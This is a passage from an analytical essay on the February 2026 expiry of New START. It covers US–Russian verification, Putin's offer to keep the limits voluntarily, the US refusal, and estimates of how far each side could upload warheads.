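But a lack of information alone does not explain why the department moved from "likely under" to "likely exceeded". If analysts had merely known less each year, they should have concluded that they couldn't tell. The later wording suggests that they saw something, perhaps new missiles or a submarine entering service, but the department has not published its evidence or the size of the suspected excess. Russia declined to discuss it when Washington raised it in 2024. If the judgement for 2025 is right, Russia exceeded the limit around the time Putin was offering to observe it for another year. An excess of a few dozen warheads would make no military difference, but it would show that Russia's pledge was less exact than the treaty.

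### Why the uncertainty grows

Estimates of Russia's launchers remain fairly good because satellites can observe them, but warhead estimates get worse as the declarations and inspections they rely on age. Russia made its last declaration in September 2022, and the last inspection took place in early 2020. Each time Russia has replaced or serviced a missile since then, it could have changed the number of warheads on it.

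Suppose Russia works on 40 different missiles a year, and American analysts may miscount the warheads on each by one. If their errors are random, the overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. The typical error in the total then grows with the square root of the number of missiles, reaching about 6 warheads after one year and 11 after three. If Russia is deliberately adding one warhead to each missile, the errors don't cancel out, and the hidden excess reaches 40 after one year and 120 after three.

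Inspections were good at catching deliberate changes. If Russia had overloaded 120 missiles, nearly a quarter of its force, ten checks in a single year would very probably have found at least one. Without those checks, the United States has to rely on signs such as unusual convoys or open silos, and on intelligence from inside Russia. The State Department had high confidence that there was no large-scale activity, which suggests that it still considers those signs useful. But it also called inspections and data "uniquely valuable" for judging compliance.

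Inspections also help a country that is complying with a treaty. If Russia stayed at 1,549 deployed warheads throughout 2023, it had no convincing way to prove this after closing its bases to inspectors and ending its data reports.

### What was left by 2025

No inspector had visited a base since 2020, and by June 2023 neither country was sending the other treaty data. Schneider (2023), in *The Death of the New START Treaty*, argued that "literally nothing" remained of the verification system and that satellites could not show whether Russia had secretly added warheads. He was right about the system the two countries had built together, but the United States could still watch Russian forces from space, and its list of Russian violations for 2024 did not include interference with satellites. The United States could still have noticed a large build-up, though probably not a slow one.

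The two countries had also lost a forum for arguing over details. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German specialists, pointed out that with the treaty in full operation, Russia could have pursued its complaint about converted American launchers and the United States could have asked about Russia's new weapons.

By 2025, New START still limited both arsenals, but the two governments exchanged almost no information under it. The United States considered the limits legally binding, while Russia treated them as a voluntary commitment. Both seem to have stayed at or near the limits, though Russia may have slightly exceeded them. This was better compliance than might be expected under a suspended treaty, and it came more from each side's wish to restrain the other than from fear of being caught. The Senate's requirement for a yearly State Department assessment lapsed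 when New START expired, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative noted, so Congress lost its regular public estimate of whether Russia was still under the limit of 1,550 warheads.

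## The expiry in February 2026 and the offer to keep the limits

By 2025 the two governments had no way under New START to prolong its ceilings beyond 5 February 2026.

### One extension, already used

The two governments could extend New START once, by up to five years. They extended it by the full five years on 3 February 2021, two days before it was due to expire.

That extension had nearly failed. The first Trump administration wanted a broader agreement before it would extend anything. In October 2020 Russia offered to extend the treaty for one year and to freeze its total number of warheads for that year if the United States did the same. The United States welcomed the idea but wanted to define what the two sides were freezing and how to verify it. Russia would accept no added conditions, and the talks stalled. Schneider writes that Putin blocked any progress in that negotiation. This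 leaves out the freeze offer, although Russia did refuse to attach verification to it.

New START had 16 days left when Joe Biden took office, and he agreed to extend it for five years without conditions. He did not need a Senate vote because the Senate had approved the extension clause with the rest of the treaty in 2010.

The five-year extension was supposed to leave time to negotiate a successor. American and Russian officials met three times under Biden for a "strategic stability dialogue", which Washington broke off after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The meetings spanned about six months, from July 2021 to January 2022. In June 2023 the Biden administration offered new talks without preconditions, but Lavrov turned them down in January 2024, citing American support for Ukraine.

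To keep a binding cap after February 2026, the United States and Russia would have needed a new treaty or an amendment to New START, and either would have needed approval from both countries' legislatures. In the US Senate, a treaty needs 67 votes if everyone is present. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats in early 2026, so at least 20 Republicans would have had to agree, compared with the 13 who voted for New START. In principle, it would have been easier for Congress to approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did with the SALT Interim Agreement in 1972. American law still permits that method.

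The day after the expiry, DiNanno said that the treaty "could not legally be further extended". He was right about the extension clause, but the two governments could have agreed to amend it if they had started early enough. New START took about a year to negotiate and another ten months to enter into force. By September 2025 less than five months remained, so an informal arrangement was the only realistic way to keep any limits without a gap.

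### What Putin offered

On 22 September 2025, Putin told his Security Council that Russia would observe the central limits for one more year if the United States "acts in a similar spirit" (Liang 2025, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*). After that year, Russia would review the situation and decide whether to continue.

Putin did not ask for a signed agreement or an American announcement, and he did not mention restoring inspections or data exchanges. Each country would have kept counting its own warheads without telling the other the result.

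Putin attached a condition to the offer, saying the arrangement would not work if the United States took steps that upset the "existing balance of deterrence". He cited American preparations to put interceptors in space. These interceptors are part of Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system. New START's ceilings did not cover them, so Russia reserved the right to end the arrangement even if the United States kept to every limit. American preparations had already begun, so Putin could have invoked the condition at almost any time.

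Early American reactions were friendly. Trump had said in July that his administration was starting to work on the issue and that lifting nuclear restrictions was "a big problem for the world". His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the offer sounded "pretty good", and on 5 October Trump told a reporter that it "sounds like a good idea to me". But Rubio and Lavrov had met in New York two days after the offer without announcing any progress, and the United States did not formally reply.

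By January Trump sounded indifferent. "If it expires, it expires," he told *The New York Times*, adding that he would make a better agreement and probably bring in "a couple of other players". He also told the paper that he would like China to take part but would do a deal with Russia alone. In *Trump on New START*, Kimball (2026) pointed out that the administration had not outlined a strategy for negotiating with either country.

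### The days around the expiry

On 4 February 2026 the Russian foreign ministry confirmed that it had received no formal answer. It considered both countries free to choose their next steps and warned that it would meet new threats with "decisive military-technical countermeasures", but it remained open to diplomacy, according to the Cyprus Mail. The same day Rubio ruled out the bilateral deal that Trump had said he would accept. *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (Kimball, 2026) quotes him as saying that arms control without China was now "impossible".

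American and Russian officials were meanwhile meeting in Abu Dhabi to discuss the war in Ukraine. Axios reported on 5 February that they had also talked about observing the limits informally for six months while they began arms control negotiations. Liang noted that Peskov confirmed the subject had come up, but American officials did not. According to Sasipornkarn (2026), in *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*, the two sides agreed in Abu Dhabi to resume high-level talks between their militaries, which they had suspended in 2021. Such talks can help prevent accidents and misunderstandings, but they do not limit weapons.

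Later that day Trump posted that "rather than extend" New START, experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". He called the old one badly negotiated and complained of gross violations. Read literally, the post rejected an extension, which Putin had not offered. The treaty could not be extended, and he had proposed only that both sides voluntarily keep to its limits. News organisations took the post as a refusal of Putin's offer, and it was the closest Moscow got to an answer.

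DiNanno set out the American position more fully on 6 February at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a forum of 65 countries. He conceded that inspections and data exchanges had been useful, but argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense while China was expanding its arsenal. He called the expiry "the end of U.S. unilateral restraint". He said a new agreement would have to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including tactical and novel ones, and address China's growth, and that the United States could enlarge its forces in the meantime if the president ordered it.

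In the speech, DiNanno did not explain where talks on such an agreement would take place or what Russia and China would gain from them, as the Arms Control Association observed. Russia would have to give up its advantage in tactical weapons, and he named nothing it would get in exchange.

DiNanno cited a precedent for distrusting informal promises. In 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons and destroy many of them. Mikhail Gorbachev, and then Boris Yeltsin, promised similar steps. These Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were political pledges with no inspections. DiNanno said that the United States had kept its word while Russia had failed to remove or destroy its weapons.

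The initiatives achieved larger reductions than New START did. The Soviet Union had well over 10,000 tactical warheads in 1991, and independent analysts now estimate that Russia has fewer than 2,000, so it evidently removed most of them. But American officials have long said that Russia kept some types it had promised to eliminate. Nobody outside Russia has been able to check, and the two governments have never settled the dispute.

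On 11 February Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would keep observing the ceilings "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. He thought Washington was in no hurry to abandon them either. Six days later Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official who had presented the evidence on Chinese testing, was asked about the reported six-month deal. He said, "I know of no such agreement," and added that the matter was still up to the president.

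### A limit, a pledge and a habit

Russia has made a conditional promise to keep the limits. The United States has promised nothing but, as far as outsiders can tell, has not added weapons. The table compares a binding limit, a promise made by both sides, and restraint that neither side has promised.

| | Binding limit | Reciprocal pledge | Present restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a government has promised | A legal duty to stay under the limit | A political promise to stay under it if the other side does | Nothing |
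| How it can lawfully end | Through the treaty's exit clause, which in New START required three months' notice | By a statement at any time | By a decision that the government may keep secret |
| What the other side may ask for | Whatever inspections and data the treaty provides | Only what the pledge includes | Nothing |
| Example | New START's ceilings until February 2026 | American and Soviet statements of 1977 | American deployments since February 2026 |

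Putin's offer might have led to an arrangement like the one in 1977, when the SALT Interim Agreement was about to expire. Washington announced that it would do nothing inconsistent with the agreement if Moscow showed similar restraint, and Moscow issued a matching statement. Neither country signed anything. Unlike in 2026, however, the two were already negotiating a successor, SALT II, and were keeping the old limits in place while they worked on it.

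A pledge also depends on how each side counts weapons, and both countries already have grounds for complaint. Russia has long disputed how the United States counts converted bombers and submarine launch tubes, and the State Department suspects that Russia has slightly exceeded the warhead limit. Lavrov has chosen to treat the United States as staying within the limits. If Moscow wanted an excuse to abandon its promise, it could return to its own count of American forces, even if those forces had not changed.

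A government can abandon a treaty as quickly as a pledge if it no longer wants to comply, as Russia did with New START in 2023. A treaty makes more difference while both governments still want to comply, because it gives them agreed definitions, a right to information and a commitment that carries over from one president to the next.

### Whether Washington should have accepted

Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, argued for a temporary deal in testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 3 February. She warned that if the United States began adding warheads to its missiles, Russia could do the same and quickly get ahead. The United States would then face a rapid Russian expansion on top of the Chinese one.

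Her argument is about speed, since most published estimates suggest that the United States could eventually load more warheads than Russia. Even so, the numbers support her concern. According to Schneider, the Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could deploy 2,475 strategic warheads without a treaty. That is about 800 more than independent analysts thought it had deployed in early 2023. Schneider puts China's growth at about 100 warheads a year based on the Pentagon's older figures, and about 200 based on his reading of a remark by Trump. Russia could therefore add as many warheads to its existing missiles and bombers as China would build in four to eight years.

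The Arms Control Association thought the offer would also have given the two countries time to negotiate. The record after 2021 is discouraging, because a five-year extension produced only three meetings. Schneider, a former Pentagon official who wrote the fullest defence of Trump's decision, noted that START I took almost a decade to negotiate and predicted that Putin would drag out any new talks. New START took only about a year, but its negotiators could adapt START I's rules, and both presidents wanted a treaty. A single year would probably have been too short to reach an agreement covering tactical weapons and China, but it could have been enough to start talks or restore the exchange of data.

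Schneider's main objection was that the offer included no verification. He argued that Russia could cheat at little risk while the United States complied. He thought that, without inspections, Russia had probably already added warheads in secret. He also quoted Christopher Bond, vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee in 2010, who had said the United States could not reliably verify the warhead limit even with New START's inspections.

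In its own assessments, the State Department suspected only a small excess, which does not support the more alarming part of this argument. Refusing the offer also did nothing to bring inspectors back. The United States has the same satellites, and the same trouble counting warheads, with or without a Russian promise. The lack of verification made the promise less valuable, but accepting it would have done harm only if it had stopped the United States from adding weapons it needed that year. Washington could also have accepted on the condition that the twice-yearly data exchange resume, which would not have required Russia to admit anyone to its bases.

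China was the administration's main reason for refusing. DiNanno called it irresponsible to extend limits with Russia while ignoring Chinese expansion, and Schneider argued that the limits would weaken American deterrence of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. This is a serious case against another ten-year treaty with Russia alone, but a weaker one against a one-year pledge, which the United States could have dropped at any time to load its stored warheads. In 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress recommended preparing plans to load some or all of those warheads, and the Pentagon could have drawn up such plans without exceeding the limits.

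Still, temporary promises can outlast their purpose, as when the United States observed the unratified SALT II treaty until 1986. Once Trump had accepted one year, he or his successor would have come under pressure to accept another, and exceeding the limits would have looked like a breach. Schneider also objected to a president maintaining the limits "by Executive fiat", without the Senate's consent. Carter and Reagan had both done so, but neither could bind the next president, so this objection applies to any informal pledge.

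DiNanno was right that Putin's offer would have left Russia's lead in tactical weapons intact, but rejecting it also left that lead intact. Rejection could have helped if it had given Washington something to trade, since Russia has repeatedly shown that it values limits on American strategic forces. But the United States seems to have stayed within the ceilings anyway. As of late September 2026, there was no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*. Russia has so far benefited from American restraint without conceding anything in return.

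Accepting the offer would therefore probably have made little difference to the size of either arsenal in 2026, but it would have given military planners on both sides a stated commitment to work from and diplomats a deadline. The administration instead kept its freedom to add weapons, which may become valuable if it decides to add any. Democrats in both houses of Congress introduced resolutions urging Trump not to enlarge the deployed force and to negotiate a successor with Russia.

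### Ten months without negotiations

Yeaw said in February that the United States had proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability. Moscow wanted to talk to Washington first. On 23 June Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, told a conference in Moscow that he had noticed American signals about discussing some of these issues bilaterally. But he said that no dialogue was under way and that a full one would require, among other conditions, a change in American policy towards Russia, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta.

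The six months discussed in Abu Dhabi would have ended on 5 August. That day Kommersant quoted a source saying that the two countries were holding no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in proposing further initiatives. Two weeks later Ryabkov said that Moscow remained open to talks, Lenta.ru reported. In September, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, Trump called for three-way negotiations with China and Russia (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit*, 2026). Peskov said three days later that bilateral talks should already have begun, because experts would need a long time to work through the details.

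Russian officials' statements were not always consistent. On 20 October, Peskov called for the dialogue to resume urgently, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported. Within hours, Ryabkov said that he did not see the conditions for resuming it. He told TASS, in remarks carried by the state broadcaster's Vesti, that the only contacts on arms control were occasional meetings between senior officials at events such as the UN General Assembly.

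These statements can be reconciled. Moscow wants bilateral talks in principle, and Peskov, in appealing for them, blamed Washington for their absence. Ryabkov was describing Russia's conditions for holding them, which include better treatment from the United States. Russia also has a practical reason to prefer bilateral limits. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired general and former head of the Russian defence ministry's treaty department, was interviewed by Averre (2026) in *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*. He called New START "the ideal" and praised its transparency, most of which Russia had ended in 2023.

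On 17 November Peskov again said that Russia and the United States, as the two largest nuclear powers, should discuss arms control urgently and before anyone else, according to RIA Novosti. Two days later Trump and Putin held separate talks at the Shenzhen summit, their first since Alaska in August 2025, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). They announced no bilateral negotiations on nuclear weapons.

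The next day Ryabkov told reporters that there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well. According to Kommersant, he said the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer, but that it was rash to treat security as only a matter of nuclear weapons when new kinds of arms were appearing. The year Putin originally offered ends on 5 February 2027, when, by his timetable, Russia would decide whether to keep observing the limits.

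## What restrains the two arsenals without a treaty

Russia and the United States could each add hundreds of strategic warheads to their deployed forces, yet as of late September 2026 neither seemed to have begun. Russia's conditional promise explains only part of this restraint, since the United States has promised nothing. Adding warheads also takes time, and each side has to consider how the other would respond.

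### What each side has

The most widely used public estimates come from four researchers at the Federation of American Scientists. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) put Russia's military stockpile at about 4,400 warheads in March (*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*) and the American stockpile at about 3,700 in February (*United States nuclear weapons, 2026*).

| Warheads | Russia | United States |
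|---|---|---|
| On land-based missiles | 892 | 400 |
| On submarine missiles | 704 | 970 |
| At bomber bases | 200 | 300 |
| Deployed tactical weapons | None known | 100 |
| In storage | 2,604 | 1,930 |
| Military stockpile | 4,400 | 3,700 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,020 | 1,342 |

About 810 of Russia's stored warheads are strategic and the rest are tactical.

The American figure is more certain. In 2024 the US government revealed that it had held 3,748 warheads in September 2023, and the team had estimated 3,708. Russia publishes nothing similar. While New START was working, the researchers could use Russia's declared totals to make an estimate for each type of missile. Since the last declaration, in September 2022, they have relied on satellite images of silos and bases, Russian news reports, and Russian commanders' year-end interviews. They expect their estimates to become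 less reliable.

In March 2026 US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, estimated that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, of which 2,600 were strategic and up to 2,000 tactical. It was the first such figure from the US government in more than three decades. The American team led by Hans Kristensen then raised its own estimate of Russia's tactical weapons, and this revision accounts for most of the apparent growth in Russia's stockpile since 2025. SIPRI judged that both countries' stockpiles stayed relatively stable during 2025, according to Defence Industry Europe, but its judgment is hardly independent of the team's because Kristensen also works with SIPRI.

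The Russian estimate puts 1,596 warheads on missiles, 46 more than New START allowed, without counting bombers. Yet the team writes that Russia appears to remain below the limits. An error of 3% would account for the difference, so the estimate can't show that Russia is over the limit, though it is consistent with the State Department's suspicion of a small excess.

### Bombers, submarines and silos

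Uploading means putting stored warheads on missiles and bombers a country already has. Bombers are the quickest to load. Kristensen and colleagues think Russia could arm its bombers in hours or days. The United States would need days or weeks to load the weapons it stores at bomber bases, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and could bring more from central depots. It took its bombers off alert in 1992, and putting live weapons back aboard would create a risk of accidents and terrorist attack.

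The United States could also give more bombers a nuclear role. Thirty of its 76 B-52s can now carry only conventional weapons. The air force says it is ready to convert them back if ordered, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. An official in the B-52 programme called the job "relatively easy" in 2024. Conversion would spread the 800 or so weapons available for bombers over more aircraft without adding any weapons.

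Submarines take longer to load because each has to return to port. Filling every American Trident missile to its maximum of eight warheads would add 800 to 900 warheads over many months. But a crew with only eight-warhead missiles could not carry out a small strike, so the navy has a reason to leave some missiles lightly loaded. The Federation of American Scientists therefore considers 400 to 500 extra warheads more realistic. It thinks Russia could add 200 to 300 warheads to its own submarines, probably also over months.

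The navy could also reopen the four tubes it disabled on each submarine to comply with New START. Congress provided $62 million for this in July 2025, or about $1.1 million for each of the 56 tubes. This is one of the few published prices for any kind of upload, and it may not cover the whole job. The War Zone says it is unclear how much work the tubes need, and the Federation expects the work to take months or years. The supply of warheads would also limit the gain. The navy has at most about 1,920 warheads for its submarines, just enough to put eight on each of 240 missiles. The extra tubes would mainly let it spread those warheads over more missiles, making smaller strikes possible.

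Land-based missiles are the slowest to change. The 400 American Minuteman III missiles carry one warhead each. About half could carry three of the type they have now, which would bring the total to 800 warheads. The United States could also put missiles in 50 empty silos, though this would probably take several years. Russia would also need several years to change the number of warheads on all its land-based missiles.

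### How far each side could go

*Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) includes a table of launchers from which we can calculate an upper limit on the number of warheads Russia's missiles could carry. On land, Russia has 40 old SS-18 missiles that can carry ten warheads each, 204 Yars missiles that can carry three each, and 80 missiles that carry one each. Together they could carry 400 + 612 + 80 = 1,092 warheads, about 200 more than the roughly 892 they carry now. The table lists 928 warheads for submarine missiles, which now carry about 704, so they have room for about 224 more.

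Russia has about 2,606 strategic warheads, deployed and stored. If it loaded its missiles to their full capacity of 2,020 warheads, it would have 586 left for bombers, 386 more than its bomber bases hold today. The same calculation works for the United States.

| Force | Deployed now | With every available warhead | Increase | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian bombers | 200 | 586 | 386 | Hours or days |
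| Russian submarine missiles | 704 | 928 | 224 | Months |
| Russian land-based missiles | 892 | 1,092 | 200 | Several years |
| Russia, total | 1,796 | 2,606 | 810 | |
| American bombers | 300 | 800 | 500 | Days or weeks |
| American submarine missiles | 970 | 1,920 | 950 | Many months |
| American land-based missiles | 400 | 800 | 400 | Probably years |
| United States, total | 1,670 | 3,520 | 1,850 | |

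On these figures, the United States could more than double its deployed strategic force, while Russia could add about 45%. Knox warned that both countries' deployed forces could double within a few years, which fits the American numbers but looks too high for Russia. Kristensen and colleagues still cite a possible Russian increase of up to 60%. That figure comes from a 2023 study and would require more strategic warheads than they now think Russia has. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said Russia's land-based missiles could carry 1,200 warheads, about 100 more than the table shows. The extra capacity would not raise Russia's total, because Russia would run out of warheads first.

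Neither side is likely to go this far. The United States plans to retire several hundred stored warheads before 2030, and both navies want some lightly loaded missiles.

### Could Russia move faster?

The United States has the larger reserve, but Rose Gottemoeller warned that Russia could upload faster. At the hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Strategic Competition in an Unconstrained, Post-New START Treaty Environment* (2026), she said she wanted to keep the limits for a year to stop Russia "sprinting away from us". She relied on the 2023 Strategic Posture Commission, on which she served. It had concluded that Russia's working production lines for warheads and missiles would let it expand its arsenal if it dropped the limits.

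Timothy Morrison, a former Trump adviser who opposed keeping the limits, gave evidence that supports her premise. He quoted Cotton as saying that Russia makes hundreds of warheads a year. In the early 1950s the United States took less than two years to build a plant near Denver and start making plutonium pits, the cores of warheads. The plant closed in 1989, and with one brief exception the country did not complete another pit for its stockpile until October 2024.

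Production matters less at the start, though, because both sides would be using warheads they already have. Many of Russia's new warheads must be replacing old ones, since its stockpile has hardly grown. The published loading times are similar for both countries. Russia may have an advantage with submarines because it keeps fewer of them at sea, but it has been slow to change the missiles in its silos. Gottemoeller's warning is more persuasive for the 2030s, when Russia could keep making warheads after using up its stored ones and the United States might still struggle to make more.

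Admiral Charles Richard, another former head of Strategic Command, told the hearing that the United States should start uploading at once because of China. He would first reopen the disabled submarine tubes and then add warheads to Minuteman missiles. He opposed another year of limits without inspections, saying it would constrain the United States more than Russia. When a senator asked what he would advise if Russia were already over the limit, he said that it probably wasn't but that nobody could be sure.

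Morrison argued that the limits had value to Russia, so Washington should agree to them only in return for talks on a cap covering all warheads. Gottemoeller answered that the Pentagon could keep preparing to upload warheads while the limits lasted, and that the treaty's lenient counting rule already let it put more weapons on its bombers. As far as outsiders can tell, the United States has since taken neither of the steps that Richard wanted taken immediately.

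### What Washington has decided

Four days after the treaty expired, The New York Times reported that the administration was reviewing options to deploy more weapons, according to TRT World's *US considers expanding nuclear arsenal, resuming underground testing* (2026). The next day, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines.

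That was probably a mistake. Congress had provided the money for work after 1 March. AlterNet's *NYT raises red flag on 'dangerous new nuclear age'* quotes a New York Times opinion article saying only that the navy "is studying whether" to reopen the tubes. In October, *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* by Howard (2026), a naval officer, still counted 20 working tubes on each submarine.

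| Weapon | Decided | Still an option |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine tubes | Congress provided $62 million | Reopening them |
| Submarines | The navy will extend the life of at least one old boat | Building more than 12 new ones |
| Land-based missiles | Congress authorised $3.8 billion for a replacement, $1.2 billion more than the Pentagon requested | Adding warheads to Minuteman |
| B-52 bombers | Congress authorised the air force to restore the nuclear role of all of them | Doing so |
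| Submarine warheads | The navy is developing a new one, the W93 | Loading more of the existing ones |

Most of these decisions maintain or replace existing forces. Only the money for the tubes and the authority over the B-52s are direct signs of a larger deployed force, and neither is an order to enlarge it. The navy once expected to extend the lives of four or five submarines but is now committed to extending only one, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Chief of Naval ops details new Ohio SSBN extension strategy* (2026). Admiral Richard Correll, who heads Strategic Command, has said he is open to a larger fleet of new submarines, as Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reported.

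New weapons will arrive slowly. Satam's *U.S. Navy Advances New W93 Nuclear Warhead for Trident Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles* (2026) described further progress on the W93 in September, but the first warhead is not due before 2034. In April the Pentagon awarded Lockheed Martin $850 million to continue developing an updated Trident missile, according to Seapower's *LM Advances Trident II D5 Modernization with $850M Award* (2026). The navy plans to test that missile from a submarine for the first time in 2036. CSIS's *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* suggests that in the meantime the administration may favour weapons it can build and deploy quickly.

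### What Russia has done

Russia shows no sign of rapidly loading more warheads onto its deployed missiles and bombers. Its biggest advance since February was a successful test on 12 May of Sarmat, the heavy missile that will replace the SS-18. The missile flew about 5,700 km in its first known success since April 2022. A test in September 2024 had badly damaged the launch silo.

In March, satellite pictures showed that six Sarmat silos at Uzhur, in Siberia, were nearly finished but probably still empty. Russia had removed the old missiles to do the work, so for now it has fewer missiles ready to fire. Sarmat will probably carry about as many warheads as the SS-18 it replaces, so the change will not greatly enlarge the force.

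Russia has claimed more progress than it has made at the Kozelsk missile base. In December 2025 Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based missiles, said that the last Yars at the base had gone into its silo, but satellite images from March 2026 showed that work on two silos there had not started. Russia had been loading only about two missiles a year at the base. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that the war in Ukraine may be taking up factory capacity that the missile programme needs.

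Russia has begun replacing its single-warhead Topol-M missiles with Yars, which will gradually create room for more warheads. The team thinks this could add several hundred, but its table lists only 68 Topol-Ms. Replacing each with a three-warhead Yars would create room for 136 more warheads.

Russia is also active with weapons that New START never limited. Gebara (2026) testified for the US Air Force in April that Russia was renovating a nuclear storage site in Belarus and training Belarusian crews to handle tactical weapons. Russia has deployed its Oreshnik missile there too. As of March, however, there was no conclusive public evidence that nuclear warheads were in Belarus. Strategic Command had predicted five years earlier that Russia's tactical arsenal would grow significantly, but so far it has not.

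### Factories, money and old missiles

The United States could upload warheads from storage for years without making new ones, but it would struggle to expand its total stock. The law requires it to make at least 80 pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, a year by 2030, and the agency responsible told Congress in 2021 that it would miss the target. Most of the pits are supposed to come from a cancelled plutonium fuel plant in South Carolina that the government is converting. The plant will not be ready until 2032 at the earliest.

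Cost restrains the building of new weapons much more than it restrains uploading. The Congressional Research Service cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that American nuclear forces will cost $946 billion over ten years. The cost of Sentinel, the missile replacing Minuteman, has risen to $141 billion, and the new Columbia submarines will cost nearly $130 billion. The $62 million for submarine tubes is very small by comparison.

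Uploading warheads competes for trained people and for time at the bases, where the air force also has to rebuild 450 silos. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026), Michael Elliott, who represented the American military in the New START talks, said he thought the Pentagon would avoid anything that interferes with the replacement programmes.

Old weapons limit what each side can do, but they can also give it a reason to put more warheads on its missiles. Minuteman entered service in 1970, and the air force has cut back its test flights to save missiles and parts. ExchangeMonitor's *Correll confident in ‘graceful transition’ from Minuteman III to Sentinel* reports that Correll has full confidence in keeping it going until Sentinel arrives. But the air force calculated in 2020 that a three-year delay to Sentinel could take about 85 missiles off alert,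 and Sentinel is now at least that late. The Pentagon could make up for the lost warheads by putting two extra ones on each of 43 remaining missiles. Russia might see this as the start of an expansion, even though the American total had not changed.

The submarine force will also shrink. Howard calculates that replacing 14 old submarines with 12 new ones will cut missile tubes by 43%, from 336 to 192. The cut is 31% from the 280 tubes in use today. The first new submarine is 17 months late. If the navy extends the service life of only one old submarine, it will have fewer than 12 in service for about three years.

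Russia's problem is more concentrated because its 40 SS-18s, which date from 1988 onwards, provide over a third of the warhead capacity on its land-based missiles. If the Sarmat, their replacement, fails again or arrives too slowly, Russia will lose much of its room to add warheads.

### Satellites and the other side's reply

A government gains little from adding warheads if its rival sees the change and matches it. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, told the Council on Foreign Relations that she could not understand how anyone expected Russia and China not to respond while the United States added weapons. This restraint depends on whether each side can see what the other is doing. Satellites would probably detect a large effort to load extra warheads onto existing missiles but could miss a small one.

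The treaty's ban on interfering with satellites has also lapsed. Russia has placed a laser called Peresvet with at least five of its mobile missile divisions to hide their movements. Kristensen and colleagues think it may be meant partly to blind spy satellites. If a satellite that watches for missile launches went blind in a crisis, its owner might suspect that an attack had begun.

Even without interference, Elliott expects intelligence agencies to replace narrow estimates with wide ranges, and commanders to ask for more weapons to cover the upper end. If the United States had counted 1,550 Russian warheads under the treaty but could later only estimate 1,500 to 1,900, cautious planners would prepare for 1,900. Russian planners would likewise prepare for the high end of their estimate of American warheads. Both forces could then grow even though neither government wanted a larger one.

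Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists and Igor Morić of Princeton have proposed that each country help the other's satellites count its missile launchers and bombers. This partial remedy would need no inspectors, but it would not show how many warheads each missile carries.

### Golden Dome

Trump's planned Golden Dome missile defence gives Russia a reason to add warheads. Suppose Russia wants to be sure 200 warheads would reach their targets after an American first strike. With no defences, 200 surviving warheads are enough. If the defences stop a share *p* of the warheads fired at them, Russia needs 200 ÷ (1 − *p*) surviving warheads. It needs 400 if the defences stop half. If they stop 90%, it needs 2,000, which is more than it now has on all its missiles. Russian missiles take ten or fifteen years to develop, so planners also have to consider the defences the United States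 might have by then.

Richard, who supports Golden Dome, accepted the first part of this reasoning. He told the Senate that the system would force an enemy to consider a much larger attack, which he saw as an advantage because it would make attacking less attractive. But needing a larger attack also gives Russia a reason to prepare for one. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, objected that the United States might spend a trillion dollars and only encourage its rivals to build more missiles. He also noted that decoys are cheap, and Richard replied that lasers and similar weapons might be too.

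Morrison suggested that fear of Golden Dome could lead Russia and China to negotiate, and wondered whether START I would have happened without Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence plan. That is possible, but Putin responded to the end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by announcing new weapons.

So far the effect is mostly on plans. Richard acknowledged that Golden Dome's capacity was still unspecified. Gottemoeller, who favours limited defences, expects Russia to demand restrictions on the system in any future talks, and would respond by bringing up Russia's own modern interceptors. But if Russia decides it must prepare for a large American defence, it has less reason to renew its promise to observe the ceilings.

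### A race or a slow increase?

Knox and the Federation of American Scientists both warned of a dangerous competition once the limits ended, although the Federation considered a maximum upload of warheads highly unlikely. Morrison predicted that the treaty would "go out with a whimper". Austin Long, a former Pentagon official who spoke to the Council on Foreign Relations, did not think the treaty's end required the United States to do anything, but he called for a modest American upload to cover new targets in China.

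The evidence on deployed forces so far supports Morrison. No public evidence shows that either side has begun a large upload, and Russia is still struggling to finish missile bases it planned years ago. The team's estimate of Russia's deployed warheads rose from 1,718 in the 2025 figure cited by the Congressional Research Service to 1,796 in March 2026, but without new Russian data, it is hard to tell how much of that rise is real.

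Current preparations give more support to those who expect the arsenals to grow. Congress has funded work on the submarine tubes, the air force says it is ready to add warheads when ordered, and Russia is replacing single-warhead missiles with ones that carry three. Golden Dome, the planned US missile defense system, adds to the pressure to expand. These signs suggest a gradual increase over several years more than a sudden race. A crisis could speed it up, since both sides could load their bombers within days.

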